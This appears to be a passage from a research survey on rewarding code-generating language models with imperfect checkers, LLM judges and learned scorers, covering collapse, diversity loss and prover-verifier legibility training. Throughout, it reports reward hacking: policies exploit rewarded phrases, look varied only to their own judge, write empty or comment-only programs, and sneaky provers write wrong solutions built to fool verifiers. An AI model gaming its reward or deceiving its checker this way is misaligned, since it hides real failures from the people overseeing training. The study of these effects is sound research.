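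To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase were better or worse than average according to the perfect checker. They then trained a separate policy for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Among common phrases, those associated with correct answers, such as "to the result", made progress stall, while those associated with wrong answers caused collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the policy ended up repeating its instructions and solving almost nothing. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers did little harm, because the policy stopped using them before it could learn to exploit them.

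This could apply to a judge that accepts wrong programs because they look conventional. On most tasks, conventional code is probably right at least as often as other code, so rewarding a conventional look would stall progress. On tasks that the policy can solve only with unconventional code, conventional programs are always wrong, so rewarding them should cause collapse, as theory also predicts.

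The outcome can also depend on the model being trained. One checker rejected English answers but accepted any wrong answer that was not in English and contained "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese but rarely wrote "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, while OLMo's collapsed.

When the perfect checker was used on one step in ten, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases, the policies kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. By analogy, running real tests occasionally might protect a policy's correctness without bringing back the unconventional code that a judge had discouraged.

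### When does dropping a habit cost nothing?

The policies recovered from false rejection because they could write something else that worked equally well and that the checker accepted. Much unconventional code can be replaced this way. For example, a policy that stops using the bit test for powers of two can use the loop and still pass the same tests.

An unusual algorithm may be harder to replace. Suppose the Josephus task allows up to 10<sup>18</sup> people and sets a limit of one second. At a billion removals per second, the simulation would take about 32 years, while the formula needs only a few operations. If the judge always rejects the formula, the policy needs another fast method, such as this one:

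```python
def survivor(n):
    if n == 1:
        return 1
    return 2 * survivor(n // 2) + (1 if n % 2 else -1)
```

Each recursive call handles one trip round the circle and removes about half the people, so 10<sup>18</sup> people need only about 60 calls. If the policy sometimes writes the recursion and the judge accepts it, training can shift the policy from the formula to the recursion with little loss.

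If the policy never writes the recursion and the judge also rejects the simulation, for being too slow, the policy learns nothing from the task. Egashira and colleagues note the same problem with checkers that reject every answer in some domain. If the judge instead overlooks the time limit, it will reward the simulation, and the policy will learn to write a program that fails.

The arithmetic experiments also used only one kind of task, so they couldn't show whether a habit dropped on one kind disappears from others. Egashira and colleagues name code generation as a next step.

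### False rejections that nobody planted

Real checkers also reject correct answers, and Gupta and Joshi found that these errors can lower the trained model's score. In one audit they describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected maths answers were correct, and the checker had usually misjudged them because of language, formatting or notation. Training with these errors gave a score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a small model corrected some of them.

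In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the checker's false rejections depended on the format of the answer, as in the arithmetic experiments. Training reached a score of 20.4, compared with 31.2 when the researchers estimated the false rejection rate during training and corrected for it. Models therefore don't always adapt to a format rule without losing performance. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the training budget and the penalty for moving away from the starting model affect whether false rejections only slow learning or also lower final performance.

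False rejections may also be most common on hard problems, where they do the most harm. One model that checked answers without a reference rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. If code judges behave similarly, their rewards will be least reliable on hard tasks, where a policy is most likely to need an unusual method.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model. Qwen models may be unusually likely to improve even when the rewards are bad. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, but mostly didn't produce similar gains in other model families. Improvement in a Qwen model trained with a faulty judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge does no harm.

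### Training on code without running it

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the run closest to using a judge's verdict as the reward. A policy wrote solutions to MBPP tasks, and a Qwen3 model read each solution along with a test and predicted whether the test would pass. Gupta and Joshi report a best reward of 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model gave the verdicts and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did. Progress stalled with the smaller model. The quality of the judge clearly mattered, but the two scores don't show whether false rejections or false acceptances caused the shortfall. The judges were also given each test's expected result, so they had to predict what the code would do but didn't have to work out what it should do.

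Other experiments replace the verdict with a score from a reward model, which is a learned scorer. *CodeScaler* compared three scorers with ordinary tests as the reward for training two Qwen3 models on 24,000 contest problems. The table shows the average share of solutions that passed the tests on four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
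| Tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| SkyworkRM | 29.3% | 35.1% |

Training with the best scorer worked better than training with tests, even though the scorer ranked a wrong solution above a correct one about 12% of the time. This may be because its scores are graded, so the policy can learn even when every program in a group passes or every program fails. In a longer run on 44,000 problems, the policy trained with SkyworkRM collapsed, and the one trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse.

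*CodeScaler* also has a minor rule that can falsely reject working code, since it gives a reward of zero to any answer with more than one code block. Such answers appeared mainly early in training, which fits the finding that policies soon stop using a format that gets no reward.

The paper suggests that the graded scores let the policy explore a wider range of solutions, but offers this as an explanation for the gains, not a measured result. There is also reason to expect a narrower range, because the scorer was trained on programs that Qwen3-8B wrote while training on tests, and its training data would have included few examples of any algorithm that Qwen3-8B rarely used.

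Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, moved to agents that repair real projects. Their scorer reads everything an agent did on a task and estimates the probability that it solved the problem. They trained the same agent with four different rewards and tested it on several benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
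| Tests and scorer | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Scorer only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

In an early comparison, two scorers were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one supported steady training and the other made it collapse. The scorer that caused the collapse was less able to separate good attempts from bad ones in general. It was also much worse calibrated. A scorer is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the patches it scores at 0.7 are correct. A judge's accuracy at choosing between programs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

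The combined reward limits the damage from a false rejection. A patch that passes the tests receives 1 plus its score, which lies between 0 and 1, and a patch that fails receives at most its score. A correct patch that passes therefore never receives less than a failing one, however low its score. But if two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.2, they receive 1.9 and 1.2, so training still favours the kind of patch that the scorer rates higher. The tests are also a source of bias, because Shum and colleagues used them to label the scorer's training data. A correct patch that failed an overly narrow test would have trained the scorer to reject similar ones.

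Judges can also shape a policy by choosing its training data. Gureja and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each pick a solution to every problem, then fine-tuned a model on the picks. The judges had to consider common programming practice as well as correctness, so the selection favoured conventional code by design. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained on solutions that had passed a fairly demanding set of tests. The two judges' selections overlapped by only 49%, and each overlapped with the tests' selection by about a third. Models trained on quite different programs can therefore be similarly capable, so pass rates alone don't show what each judge's selection left out.

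Pass rates can rise even when the reward doesn't judge correctness. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, found that static analysis improved three of four models when used as the only reward. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that guiding a model's verdicts with a list of typical errors led to a 17.5% gain in patches that were not empty and caused no execution error, though such patches can still be wrong.

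### What happens to style and variety?

Training can make a model's output less varied even when tests supply the reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a model trained on whether its code passed kept 90% of its original variety on coding tasks, while the same model trained with more general rewards kept all of it. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), researchers taught a model to write solutions to database queries in five styles and then trained it with GRPO. Afterward, most of its output was in a single style.

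The second result came from training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which mainly discourages output that the starting model would rarely produce. A different penalty, known as forward KL, discourages the model from losing output that the starting model would produce, and it preserved the styles much better. It might also slow the loss of unconventional code under a biased judge, but the experiment didn't include such a judge.

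*Beyond pass@k* (2026) rewarded a model for writing varied programs, measuring variety with JPlag, a tool for detecting copied code. When variety was the only thing rewarded, the programs became more varied, but most of them no longer worked. Adding the same measure to a reward for correctness improved the results when the model had several attempts at each task.

Asking a judge to reward different approaches didn't work in mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), the judge that supplied the reward rated the trained policies' solutions as more varied than a second judge did, and the second judge found that the underlying strategies had become more alike. The policies had apparently learned to look varied to the judge that rewarded them. For code, *DivAlgo* (2026) offers a benchmark that compares solutions by their data structures and techniques, but nobody appears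 to have used it on a policy trained on a judge's rewards.

There is little evidence on how rewards affect readability. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, found no well-documented study that rewarded readability with such a scorer and then measured it independently. It does describe a policy that, when trained only for quality, learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Milder training towards a style can also reduce correctness. When a model called MPCoder learned to imitate individual users' Java style, its style score rose from 46.29 to 66.18, but the share of test problems it solved fell from 30.49% to 26.18%.

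### The case for code that a checker can follow

The pressure towards conventional code may also have a benefit. People have to review and maintain programs, but rewarding a policy only for passing tests does not train it to write code that they can follow. Rewarding code that a weaker model can check might keep the code readable.

The main evidence concerns grade-school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether each one was right.

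The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller verifier in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In its helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that do.
3. The next verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

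By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could at the start, and the prover had become much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

The researchers' most effective reward deliberately penalized some correct solutions. A helpful solution that the verifier scored below the group's average earned −1, whether it was right or wrong. If the score was 0.5 above average, a correct solution earned 0.5 and a wrong one earned −0.5. A correct but unconvincing solution therefore earned less than a wrong but convincing one. Training went less well when the researchers tried a reward that put correctness first.

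A later experiment suggests that solutions can be made easier to check without losing accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and they note that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

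Neither experiment trained a model on code, although Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an efficient but cryptic sorting program. On the Josephus task, the single-model method might push the policy to replace the formula with a simulation. With Kim and Lee's method, a second model could leave the formula unchanged and explain why it works, so the user would get a fast program and a way to check it.

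An ordinary judge used as a reward may not favour readable code. Moon and colleagues found that random variable names made most judges more lenient, so a policy trained with one of those judges could learn to write meaningless names. Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly retrained the verifier on solutions written to fool it. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. A strong judge can follow code that people can't, so it is unlikely to reject it.

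Readability can also be rewarded separately. A program could earn most of its reward by passing tests and a small bonus for being easy to check, much as in the combined reward that Shum and colleagues used. Training would still favour conventional code somewhat, but no working program would score below a broken one for being unusual.
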